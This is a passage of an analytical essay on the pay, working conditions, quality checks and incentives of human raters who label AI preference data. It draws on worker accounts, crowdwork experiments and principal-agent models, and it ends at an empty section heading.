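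Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said the firm told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something, instead of researching it, because it wanted as many data points as possible. A label made this way partly records Gemini's output, although the developer has paid for a human judgment. Other projects forbid the practice. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that contractors had lost their places on ChatGPT projects for using AI to complete evaluation tasks, under rules that also banned the writing tool Grammarly.

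Insecure work can lead people to keep going when they are tired. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. Mercor then offered her another, judging chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. The briefing was at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Having just lost one job without warning, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. She does not say whether her last ratings that night were worse than her first.

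Others blame the instructions. A fact-checker in Florida described guidelines that went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. If guidelines change mid-project, careful raters may disagree because they have read different versions, and their agreement rate would fall just as it would if they had stopped paying attention.

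Accounts like these are good evidence that certain practices exist. One reliable witness is enough to establish that a platform cancels pay when a timer runs out, however that witness came to be interviewed. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how many labels are wrong as a result, because nobody inspected these workers' labels or compared them with labels from similar people who had more time. The workers' own impressions could mislead in either direction. A rater who feels rushed may still choose the answer they would have chosen after ten minutes, and one used to skimming may not notice any problem. To measure the effect, a vendor would have to randomly assign raters to a short or long time limit and give both groups the same pairs of answers.

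### What the companies say

Scale AI, which owns Outlier, gave AFP the fullest reply. It said it always warned workers about sensitive topics, let them stop a task at any time, and offered mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. It also said its pay bands were clear and its hourly rates matched or exceeded the minimum wage wherever it operated. It declined to comment on the lawsuits against it.

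Parts of this reply are compatible with the workers' complaints. A rater may be free to stop a distressing task but lose income by doing so. A Telus worker said that workers there who opted out of sensitive content might have no tasks. An hourly rate above the minimum wage may also fall below it once unpaid waiting time is included. The claim about minimum wages is harder to reconcile with AFP's own report that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take several hours. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid queue time and invasive screen monitoring, though a settlement does not establish that the claims were true.

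Mercor has defended a pay cut by saying that the new project offered steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Raters who had run out of tasks might welcome that. But at the lower rate, raters would have to work longer to earn as much as before, and the longer hours could make them more tired.

### How much researchers disclose

Academic papers could fill some of the gaps, because researchers who publish a dataset can report how they treated the people who labelled it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how often they do, using 1,603 papers from major language-research venues between 2018 and 2025, which described 2,667 annotation tasks of all kinds. Papers stated how they had recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7%. The study describes pay as substantially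 underreported. Papers in which people evaluated a model's output left out pay, recruitment and training more often than papers that created a dataset.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details from the papers. On a test set of 72 tasks, its answers matched those the researchers had agreed on about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human readers matched each other. The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "human evaluation", so the true reporting rates may be lower. Some raters may also have had training that the papers do not mention.

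Reporting improved until about 2021 and has improved more slowly since, even though the main conferences introduced a checklist on responsible research in 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that every paper state the annotators' pay, training and expertise, among other details. Their list does not include working hours or time limits, so a paper could follow it fully without stating how long raters had for each pair.

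## Does higher pay produce better labels?

Experiments on other kinds of online work give some support to the idea that raters would label more carefully if they were paid more. In a few of them, better-paid workers made fewer mistakes, though the gains tended to be modest. In others, they did more work but not better work. None of the experiments described below asked people to compare a language model's answers, so their relevance to preference labels depends on how similar the tasks are.

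### How a raise could work

Higher pay could improve labels in three ways. Raters may try harder to keep a job that pays more than their alternatives (economists call such pay an efficiency wage). Higher pay may also attract better raters, who would have turned down a lower rate. And raters who feel fairly treated may work more carefully.

Giving current raters a raise can improve labels if higher pay makes raters work harder or feel fairly treated. It will do little if higher pay works by attracting better raters, and the developer will then have to recruit again.

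If an employer advertises one project at $15 and another at $25, any difference in label quality could come from who takes the job, how much they want to keep it, or how grateful they are for the pay. To rule out selection, the employer can recruit everyone at $15 and then raise the pay of a random half to $25. Both halves then contain the same kind of people, although those with the raise may be grateful as well as keen to keep the job. To isolate selection, the employer can advertise $15 to some people and $25 to others at random, then pay $25 to everyone who accepts. Any difference then comes from who took the job, apart from the effect of the pleasant surprise on those who expected $15. To measure that effect, the employer needs a group of people willing to work at either rate, half of whom learn about the $25 before they accept and half afterwards.

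### Proofreading and spotting differences

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents. Some then learned that they would get another dollar however well they did, and these workers found on average 1.3 more mistakes than those who got only the 50 cents. The higher pay cannot have attracted better proofreaders, because nobody knew about it when they accepted.

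Ho and colleagues think that fear of rejection explains much of this. A client on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which leaves the worker with no pay and a lower approval rating. Workers therefore lose more by doing a better-paid job badly. To test this explanation, the researchers promised some workers payment for finding a single mistake, and put the first mistake near the top of the article. The guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers paid 50 cents and by 1.3 among those paid $1.50, so people evidently work harder when they think a client might refuse to pay.

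The same figures, however, suggest that fear of rejection was not why the extra dollar helped. If it had been, the dollar should have made less difference to workers whose payment was guaranteed, but the averages imply that the better-paid workers in this group still found about 1.5 more mistakes than the rest. Ho and colleagues did not report a test of this comparison, and some workers may not have trusted the guarantee. Still, gratitude for an unexpected dollar would explain the pattern at least as well as fear of rejection.

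Their next experiment tested directly for gratitude. They invited 800 people who had agreed to hear about future tasks and randomly assigned them to four groups of 200. The task was to say whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. One group was offered 50 cents and another $1.50. A third accepted the task at 50 cents and was then told of an extra dollar, and the fourth could earn a bonus for accuracy. The work took about nine minutes, so 50 cents came to roughly $3.40 an hour and $1.50 to $10.20.

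Both groups guaranteed $1.50 judged more pairs correctly than the group paid 50 cents, and they did not differ significantly from each other, so the surprise seems to have added little. Fairness may still have played a part, since workers who see a decent rate before accepting may appreciate it as much as those who learn of it just afterwards.

These are probably the best experiments on the question, but the statistical evidence is not overwhelming. The three comparisons between higher and lower pay gave p-values of 0.036, 0.030 and 0.047, after correction for the number of comparisons. All came from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double the values and put all three above the usual 0.05 threshold. I think two-sided tests would have been better, because some workers and researchers believe very high pay makes work worse. Still, two experiments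 with different tasks and workers gave the same result, which is more convincing than either alone.

### Does fairness matter more than the amount?

By contrast, in a study by Gilchrist and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues summarise, an unexpected raise mattered more than the rate itself. On oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs, workers who accepted a job at $3 an hour and then had their rate increased to $4 did better work than those who accepted and received $3, and better than those who knew from the start that they would get $4.

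Ho and colleagues point out that the oDesk jobs took three hours and their own took minutes. A rater who spends weeks on a project is more like the oDesk worker, and may well respond to a client's generosity. But after a month at $4 an hour, the raise is no longer a surprise, and people may think of it as the normal rate. A three-hour job is too short to show whether they would still take extra care by then.

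In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) paid 152 people either 40 cents or $1.00 for about eight minutes' work (roughly $3 or $7.50 an hour) and asked them whether the pay was fair. One task was to click a moving target as often as possible in two minutes. The other checked whether people had read an instruction not to answer the question on the screen. The better-paid workers rated their pay fairer, at an average of 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.9, but they did not do significantly better on either task.

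In Ye and colleagues' study, workers paid $1.00 made about four fewer clicks than workers paid $0.40, out of an average of 147, a gap small enough to be chance. The paper still concludes that higher pay increased clicks by making workers feel fairly treated. In its statistical model, the $1.00 rate raised the fairness rating by 0.75 points, and each point was associated with 5.6 more clicks, or about four extra clicks in all. But in the same model, the higher rate reduced clicks by about eight in other ways, which more than offset that gain.

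The link between fairness and clicking is also open to doubt, because the researchers randomised pay but not how fair workers felt it was. They asked about fairness after the task, so people who had done well may have been in a better mood when they rated their pay. The two groups may also have differed, because workers saw the rate before accepting and the researchers offered the two rates at different times, when different people may have been online.

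Fairness may affect label quality mostly at the bottom of the pay scale. *Fair payment*, a guide from Turkopticon, which campaigns for Mechanical Turk workers, warns that these workers expect a fair wage and do not respect clients who offer extremely low rates. If workers are careless partly because the pay insults them, raising it from $3 to $12 an hour should improve quality more than raising it from $15 to $25.

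According to a reader's summary of Litman and colleagues' 2015 study of workers in the US and India, pay affected the quality of the data when it was around the minimum wage, but only the quantity when it was lower. The summary is a single line collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, so it is weak evidence, but this pattern could help explain why studies of pay have conflicting results. Two experiments might each double the pay, one from $1 to $2 an hour and the other from $5 to $10, and only the second would pay enough for workers to think the task was worth some care.

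### Better workers or harder work?

Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, tried to measure effort and selection in the same experiment. About 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers tagged images in sets of five and said whether each image was suitable for a general audience. A set paid between 5 and 50 cents, and each worker's rate changed at random every day for six days. Workers could take the job one day and decline it the next.

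This gave two measures for each person. The rate on a particular day shows how the worker responds to pay, and the lowest rate they accepted during the experiment roughly indicates the least they would work for. If people who hold out for better pay are also more accurate at any given rate, a higher offer should improve quality by attracting them.

Hassairi found both a selection effect and an effort effect, and concluded that selection was stronger. It was twice as strong as effort in one version of the analysis and about four times as strong in the preferred version. The effort effect was tiny. For the same worker on different days, pay of 50 cents rather than 5 was associated with about 0.06 more correct judgements per set of five images. Workers already averaged about 4.5 out of five, so they had little room to improve.

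I would not put much weight on the ratio between the two effects. Workers took part on fewer than two days each on average. For someone who worked only one day, the lowest rate accepted is that day's rate, so we cannot separate their response to pay from their reluctance to work for less. The estimated effect of pay also depends on the method. When Hassairi averaged all of each worker's tasks, higher pay went with lower accuracy.

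Another of Hassairi's results fits the idea that higher pay improves work by making the job worth keeping. Pay had no detectable effect on the quality of a worker's final task, but its effect on a task was larger the more tasks the worker did afterwards. Workers who planned to stay may have been protecting their future earnings, although people who liked the work might also have stayed longer and taken more care. If workers were protecting future earnings, a high rate will have less effect on raters whose projects can stop without warning, because they can't count on earning it next week.

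Selection may matter more for specialist raters than Hassairi's experiment can show. Recognising an unsuitable photograph takes no special training, but a layperson cannot spot a wrong dose in a medical answer, however much they are paid. Paying enough to hire a pharmacist would improve that label even if the pharmacist worked no harder than the layperson.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers often cite Mason and Watts (2009), who paid workers to put images in order and find words among jumbled letters. Ho and colleagues recount that higher pay led these workers to complete more tasks but not to do each one better. Other results are mixed. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software for collecting data from online workers, cites Aker and colleagues (2012) for a significant improvement in quality with higher pay, and Feng and colleagues (2009) for quality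 that rose with pay up to a certain rate and then fell. In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon found that the level of pay substantially affected the effort and attention of Mechanical Turk workers.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues checked whether people who took longer did better work. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, and in the image task with 0.17 more correct answers. They found no significant relationship between time and accuracy in two other tasks, copying out handwriting and transcribing speech. Even a one-dollar bonus for accuracy did not clearly improve the work on those two tasks, so an unconditional raise probably would not have improved it either.

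The bonus seems to have failed for a different reason in each task. Workers without a bonus already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They transcribed only 75% of the spoken words correctly, but the speakers had strong accents, and listening harder may not have made the words clearer.

Higher pay should help most when raters are skimming long answers. A rater who reads only the first paragraph of each answer could find more errors by reading the rest, but once the rater has read both answers, more time may not make a close choice any easier. Raters also need enough time for each task, because higher pay can't get them to read the full answers if the task expires before they can finish.

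Workers' expectations about what work will be accepted may also explain some of the conflict. Ho and colleagues suggest that instructions or a tutorial had made the required standard clear to Mason and Watts's workers. Workers who know the standard can meet it and stop, whatever the rate. Those who are unsure of it may do extra work to be safe, and more of it when the job pays well. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which better-paid workers decide that the task is worth more and so feel no better paid than anyone else.

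*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* notes that the earlier studies in which higher pay improved the work all used tasks with objectively correct answers, so the client could check them. A rater comparing two pieces of advice may suspect that nobody can prove a label wrong. If so, the fear of losing a well-paid job gives the rater little reason to be careful.

When raters do expect their labels to be checked, the check is usually a comparison with the labels of a colleague or senior rater. Higher pay gives raters more to lose by disagreeing, so it could add to the compliance that Munir and colleagues describe and raise agreement without improving the labels. Proofreading doesn't have this problem, because a worker can please the client only by finding real mistakes.

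Results also depend on when workers learn about the higher rate. If they learn about it only after accepting the job, an experiment can measure whether higher pay increases effort but not whether it attracts better workers. If high pay helps mainly by changing who applies, such an experiment will show little benefit, while an employer who advertises the same rate could see a clear improvement.

### Can pay be too high?

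Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked Mechanical Turk workers what affects their effort. Of the 148 workers left after removing spam and incomplete responses, 49% said that higher pay made them put in more effort. The lowest pay they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour, and most said they had based their minimum on what they could earn elsewhere.

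Half is a low share, given that workers have an interest in saying that better pay leads to better work, particularly to researchers who set pay rates. Some of the other half may take the same care at any rate they accept. For them, higher pay would have only a selection effect, changing whether they took the job but not how well they did it.

One worker told Huang and colleagues that extremely high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them all. The researchers concluded that high pay attracts spammers and forces attentive workers to speed up. This is plausible and would explain the fall in quality that Feng and colleagues reported, but one worker's comment does not show how common the problem is or at what pay rate it begins.

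Rushing of this kind depends on how the client distributes the work. If tasks come from a shared pool and pay a fixed sum each, someone else may take the next good task while a rater is still working on the last one. Raters with a fixed number of paid hours don't have to compete this way. Some AI projects involve competition like that on Mechanical Turk. The communications expert who spoke to bianet said that other people took new tasks within seconds. A raise on a project like hers could make the labels worse, unless the platform also reserved a share of the tasks for each rater.

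### Meaning as another motive

Raters may also take more care if they think the work matters. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this on 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the US and India. The workers earned 10 cents for marking the centres of 90 cells in a medical image, and could then do more images for a cent less each time, down to 2 cents. One group learned that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. Another heard only about "objects of interest". A third also got no explanation and knew that the researchers would discard their work.

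People who were told the purpose of the work did more of it. Among those told about tumours, 81% completed at least one image, compared with 76% of those told nothing about the purpose. The share who completed five or more was 46%, compared with 37%, although the rate had by then fallen to 6 cents. But knowing the purpose did not significantly improve accuracy, so its effect was much like that of higher pay in Mason and Watts's experiments.

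Accuracy did fall among workers who knew that nobody would use their labels. The share of cells they marked within two pixels of the centre was 7 percentage points lower than in the group given no explanation. One simple explanation, which Chandler and Kapelner also offer, is that people had no reason to be precise when nobody was going to check. A sense of pointlessness fits the results less well, because the two groups rated the work about equally meaningful after the task.

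Telling raters what the labels are for would cost a developer little, and it might improve the labels by making the task clearer. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what would have helped with confusing questions, 69% chose knowing the question's purpose. For example, a rater who knows that a chatbot will advise anxious people can better judge how much warmth should count. Chandler and Kapelner's task could not show this benefit because it involved locating the centres of cells, and the correct location doesn't depend on the image's purpose.

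### Which experiment comes closest to preference labelling?

Of these tasks, Hassairi's image ratings are the most similar in form to preference labelling. Workers made quick, repeated judgements about what other people would find acceptable, and the researchers compared those ratings with their own judgements. But the images were much easier to judge. The unsuitable ones came from searches for things like amputations and gangrene, while the suitable ones showed gardens, food and animals. Most were closer to gold questions than to a choice between two competent answers, so the tiny effect of pay on effort may be weak evidence about harder pairs.

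Ho and colleagues' proofreading task is a better guide to how pay affects the reading raters do before they judge. If two long answers differ mainly because one contains a mistake, the rater has to find it, and more effort should help. I therefore expect a raise to improve labels more on long factual answers than on short answers that differ in tone. I expect almost no effect for the nervous speaker's two replies, which take seconds to read.

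A direct trial would not be hard to run. A developer could recruit raters at $15 an hour, raise the pay of a random half to $25 after they had started, and give both halves the same mixture of pairs and the same generous time limit. If raters guessed on a fifth of their pairs and the raise made them fully careful, about 160 repeated pairs in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, as in the test of long shifts suggested earlier. Detecting it by comparing labels with the majority view, on pairs that divide people 75 to 25, would take about 1,250 pairs in each half. Both figures assume that labels are independent, so a trial with many labels from each rater would need more pairs.

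The trial should last at least several weeks, to see whether any improvement lasts after the surprise wears off. It would also need a third group, recruited at an advertised $25, to test whether the higher rate attracts better raters. Repeats alone could not show this, because a pharmacist and a layperson may rate a medical answer equally consistently, so someone qualified would have to check which of them had noticed a wrong dose.

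## How does the way raters are paid affect their effort?

A rater paid $15 an hour and a rater paid 50 cents a comparison earn the same if each comparison takes two minutes, but only the second earns more by working faster. How raters are paid can change the labels even when how much they are paid stays the same. Companies may pay a fixed fee for each label, pay by the hour with a time limit on each task, add a bonus for passing checks, or refuse to pay for work they reject.

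### Fees, time limits and rejections

Raters paid a fixed fee per comparison earn more by completing more comparisons. At 50 cents each, a rater who cuts the time per comparison from two minutes to one raises their hourly earnings from $15 to $30. A rater who clicks after ten seconds without reading makes $180 an hour, unless a quality check catches them.

A check deters guessing only if the penalty for failing it is large. Suppose one pair in 20 is a gold question and the rater can't tell which. A guess on a gold question is wrong half the time, so the company catches only 2.5% of guesses. Each guess saves 110 seconds, worth about 46 cents at $15 an hour. To make guessing not worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed $18, the fee for about 37 comparisons. If the company only withholds the 50 cents for the failed question, the rater loses little more than a cent per guess on average. Losing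 a place on a project would be a large enough penalty if weeks of work remained.

Hourly pay removes the gain from rushing, but it pays raters for time on the clock even if they don't spend it reading. If the company pays $15 an hour for up to five minutes per pair of answers, a rater can guess at once, leave the window open for five minutes and collect $1.25. A rater who spends ten minutes reading both answers gets no more, as the Telus worker described.

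A long recorded response time is weak evidence of care, because minimum response times also tempt workers to do other things while they wait. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of Mechanical Turk workers said they spent the extra minutes on other things when a task had a minimum time. The paper also quotes a forum user who finished a survey, made lunch, checked some messages and then submitted it.

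Economists know more about hourly pay in other trades than in labelling. Ho and colleagues describe Lazear's study of a car-glass company, where workers' performance improved significantly after the company switched from hourly pay to a fee for each unit installed. But a driver will probably notice a badly fitted windscreen, while a careless preference label may never be caught, so paying raters per label instead of per hour could increase the number of labels and lower their quality.

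When the client can withhold the fee, raters have a reason to avoid whatever leads to rejection. The proofreading experiment showed that this threat produces effort. On Mechanical Turk, many clients also screen applicants by approval rating, the share of a worker's tasks that clients have accepted. A worker with three rejections in 100 tasks has a rating of 97%. That worker needs 50 more approvals in a row to qualify for a client who requires 98%, or 200 for one who requires 99%.

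A client that withholds pay for bad preference labels has to decide which labels are bad. Suppose it pays 50 cents for a label only when it matches a careful colleague's, on pairs where 75% of people prefer one response and 25% prefer the other. A careful rater who spends two minutes on each pair matches 62.5% of the time and earns about $9.40 an hour. A rater who guesses every ten seconds matches half the time and earns $90 an hour. Withholding the fee for mismatches cuts the careful rater's income by more than a third, and guessing is still far more profitable.

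### Why raters settle near the pass mark

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the commitment level η, also model how a rater would choose it. They use a principal-agent model, in which an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries. The company announces a payment rule, and the rater chooses the η that best balances expected pay against effort. The company checks n labels and sees only whether each one passes, for example by matching the rater's earlier label for the same pair. It pays a bonus if enough of them pass.

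Suppose the company repeats 100 pairs and pays the rater $100 if at least 86 match, which is the average for a rater at η = 0.8 when δ = 0.1. Suppose also that the rater would need $80 to make up for the effort of judging every pair carefully, or $8 for each tenth of the pairs. The table shows the rater's options.

| Pairs judged with care | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of effort | Net gain |
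|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Almost 100% | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| 93% | 98% | $98 | $74 | $24 |
| 80% | 57% | $57 | $64 | −$7 |
| 0% | Almost 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The rater does best with a match rate of about 93%. Above that, the bonus is nearly certain, so more care takes effort and adds almost nothing to expected pay. Well below it, slacking a little more puts the bonus at serious risk. If the company repeats 1,000 pairs and requires 860 matches, luck matters less, so the rater needs a smaller safety margin and settles at about 86%.

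The company can respond by raising the pass mark, but it cannot so easily remove the risk that a rater misses the bonus through bad luck. Raters who face this risk will want higher average pay in return. Liu and colleagues measure the company's loss relative to an ideal case in which it observes η directly, and show that this loss depends mainly on how much the rater's pay varies by chance.

In the example, more checks reduce the chance of missing the bonus only from just under 2% to about 0.6%, because raters cut their effort as the test becomes more accurate. A rater who kept matching 93% of the time would have practically no chance of falling short of 860 matches in 1,000.

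The mathematics follows from the rater's choice of margin. The variance of the match rate shrinks as 1/n. The rater stops adding care when the improvement in the chance of a bonus is no longer worth the effort, which happens at a distance of roughly √(log n / n) above the mark. The remaining chance of failure is proportional to the variance divided by that distance:

(1/n) ÷ √(log n / n) = 1/√(n log n).

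The company's loss shrinks at the same rate.

When pay is proportional to measured quality, the rater has no threshold to settle near. The company in the example could pay $2 for each match above 50, the average for someone guessing. Judging another tenth of the pairs with care would add about 4.5 matches, earning the rater $9 for $8 worth of effort, so the rater would do best by judging every pair with care. Luck still affects the total, but lucky and unlucky matches tend to offset each other, and the loss shrinks as 1/n.

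Going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts the loss to a tenth under proportional pay and to about a quarter under an all-or-nothing bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment rule can beat proportional pay's rate of 1/n, where n is the number of checks. These rates describe only how fast each loss falls as checks increase, so a company that makes only 30 checks cannot tell from them which rule is cheaper.

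### What the model assumes

The loss exists only because the model's raters dislike risk. Raters who cared only about their average pay would not need extra pay to accept uncertainty, so the right proportional rule would lose nothing even with a single check. Disliking risk seems the more realistic assumption for someone who depends on the income to pay rent.

In the model, raters can also slack by small degrees. If they could only work hard or not at all, a test could easily tell the two apart, and the loss from an all-or-nothing bonus would shrink exponentially, according to a proof by Frick and colleagues (2023) that Liu and colleagues cite. But a real rater can skim one pair in 20, so the model's slower rate probably describes labelling better. The company must also know roughly how burdensome the rater finds the effort to choose the right bonus.

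A more serious problem is again that raters can take a shortcut. A rater who always picked the longer answer would pass every repeat and collect the $100 for almost no effort. The bonus makes this shortcut the most profitable choice in the example, whereas a lazy rater would otherwise have no particular reason to be consistent. A company that pays for self-consistency therefore needs another check that exposes shortcuts, such as gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

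### Do bonuses improve the work?

Experiments on other tasks suggest that a bonus for good work can be more effective than a raise. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, some workers could earn an extra dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that others found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus, the same gain as when the extra dollar was guaranteed. But the bonus scheme cost about 97 cents a worker in total, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. On the image-comparison task, workers with a bonus for 80% accuracy did better than every other group, including workers guaranteed the same $1.50. That result was also statistically stronger than the study's results for higher pay.

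The bonus has to be large enough to notice. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect on the number of mistakes found. Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with finding 1.4 more mistakes. This may explain why Shaw and colleagues, whose study Ho and colleagues also describe, saw little benefit from three-cent bonuses. In a laboratory study by Gneezy and Rustichini, very small bonuses made students do worse on IQ questions than no bonus.

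The exact pass mark mattered less, within limits. Workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes improved about as much as those who had to find 75%, though the evidence for the lower mark was weaker. Workers who had to find all of them showed no clear improvement, perhaps because some thought they couldn't.

The wording of the target affected how many mistakes workers found. Each article contained 20 mistakes, so workers told to find 25% of those found by others needed at most five. Yet they found 1.9 more than workers told to find five. This fits the idea that people aim for roughly the required number when they know it, but do extra to be safe when the target is a percentage of an unknown total. However, the workers with a target of five read as far down the article as the others, so they did not simply stop at the fifth mistake.

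Ho and colleagues mention a study by Harris that is closer to preference labelling. Harris asked online workers to judge how relevant CVs were, and found that performance bonuses increased both the quality of their judgements and the time they spent on them. Harris needed a standard for scoring the judgements, which a company that collects preferences may not have.

Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to check whether workers who take longer do better work, as they did in proofreading but not in transcription. A labelling company could similarly use repeated pairs to check whether raters who take longer are more consistent. If they aren't, paying for greater consistency may achieve little.

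### Gold questions and a small experiment

Bonuses can also depend on how raters answer gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They propose choosing the pairs on which a trained reward model is most confident. On most of six public datasets, the model agreed with the recorded preference on over 90% of its most confident tenth of pairs. They recommend using a few tens of such questions, up to about a hundred, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

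The test involved 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding paid study participants. Each person read nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions. Half of the participants saw these two unchanged, while the other half saw them with an added sentence identifying the question as an attention check and giving the answer to select.

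Among people who saw the ordinary gold questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With the openly instructed checks, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary gold questions separated better raters from worse ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the instructed checks.

The experiment does not show that either kind of check made anyone work harder. According to the paper's appendix, the two groups differed only in the type of check. Both had the same base payment and could earn a bonus worth half of it for answering the gold questions correctly. Liu, Cai and colleagues interpret the larger gap as a stronger influence on raters' behaviour, but it could also mean that one check sorted raters better without changing what they did. To measure improvement, they would have needed to offer the bonus to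 a random half of the raters and compare the two halves' average scores on the other pairs.

Even the evidence on sorting is weak. With 45 people in each group and seven scored pairs per person, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of at least five points, so a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. Some careful raters may also have failed the instructed checks. One check, as printed in the appendix, required raters to select the less safe answer, although the task was to choose the safer one, so anyone who judged the answers properly but overlooked the added sentence would have failed.

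### Handing the work to a chatbot

Raters paid by the label can also save time by asking a chatbot to choose. Unlike a rater who guesses, a chatbot will usually answer an easy gold question correctly, and it will probably make the same choice if it is shown the same pair again. A rater who uses one could therefore pass the checks and earn the bonus, and the company would be paying human rates for a chatbot's preferences.

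Most measurements of chatbot use come from writing tasks and surveys. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), cited by Huang and colleagues, estimated that within a year of ChatGPT's release, 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a five-minute survey in which 83.7% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk were flagged as using language models, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

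The samples are small and a flag is not proof, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Everyone in the survey had an approval rating above 98%. If the flags are even roughly right, letting clients reject bad work had not kept these workers out, even after years, probably because clients had not noticed the bad work or had not bothered to reject it.

These rates may not apply to preference labelling. Pasting two short answers into a chatbot could be slower than simply choosing one, while for two long technical answers the chatbot would save much more time. Detection is also harder, because a preference label may be a single click and Huang and colleagues found written answers the most useful for spotting spam.

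### Fraud at Scale AI

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore, 2025) recounts an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI, the fast-growing company that owns Outlier. According to internal documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded a programme meant to employ experts to train Google's models, and submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

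Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through a tool for detecting AI-written text.

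Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can receive a lot of spam and remove most of it. The reporting is good evidence that people submitted fraudulent work, but it does not establish how much of it reached Google. Most of the examples also concern written material, which reviewers can inspect more easily than a choice between two answers.

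Some raters may not be the people the platform hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement there showed the dashboard of an Outlier account. If someone buys an account, the company can't learn anything about the person now making the labels from the original owner's test results and qualifications.

### The case against tight checking

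Strict rules meant to catch fraud also punish honest raters. The earlier rule fails anyone with 17 or fewer matches in 20 repeats. In a workforce of 90 careful raters and ten slack ones at η = 0.8, it would fail about seven of the careful raters and five or six of the slack ones. If the company ran the test every week, a careful rater would have about an even chance of failing at least once in ten weeks.

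Platforms sometimes ban workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that publicly accessible Scale AI spreadsheets labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who compared pairs of model answers for about 15 hours over three days. He said he had earned $20 to $30 when the platform suspended him for breaching its policy, and that he received nothing. He also said he could not get a proper explanation. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions, and an outsider cannot tell whether the suspension was justified.

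Checks that compare raters with one another can also discourage honest answers. Suppose a quarter of people would give the nervous speaker the blunt advice, and the company pays only for labels that match a careful colleague's. A rater who prefers the blunt answer has a 25% chance of earning the fee by labelling honestly, and a 75% chance by choosing the warm answer instead. Shaw and colleagues tried four performance-based schemes, and the only one that significantly changed the quality of work penalised workers for disagreeing with others. Such a penalty may be useful when a task has correct answers, but in preference labelling it could hide the disagreement the developer needs to know about.

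Gold questions chosen by a reward model carry a milder version of this risk. Raters earn money for agreeing with a model trained on earlier preferences, so any mistakes in those preferences become part of the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having people review the questions first, which would reduce the problem.

Finally, a payment rule works only if raters believe that good work will earn the money. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 73% of workers said bonuses made them try harder, a larger share than for higher pay, but some added that this was true only with a client they trusted to pay. Ho and colleagues write the worker's calculation as

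p × P(accepted, given q) + b × P(bonus, given q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, q is the quality of the work and c(q) is the cost of producing it. Both probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. If rejections seem arbitrary, the worker will expect the same chance of payment at any quality. Only the cost of effort then depends on q, and the best choice is to do as little as possible.

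Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that clients state their requirements clearly and explain each rejection. A company can tell raters what it counts as a careful judgement, and why it rejected a label, without revealing which pairs it will check. This makes the advice compatible with the proofreading result, in which workers with an exact target found fewer mistakes.

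## Do fatigue and distress change raters' judgements?

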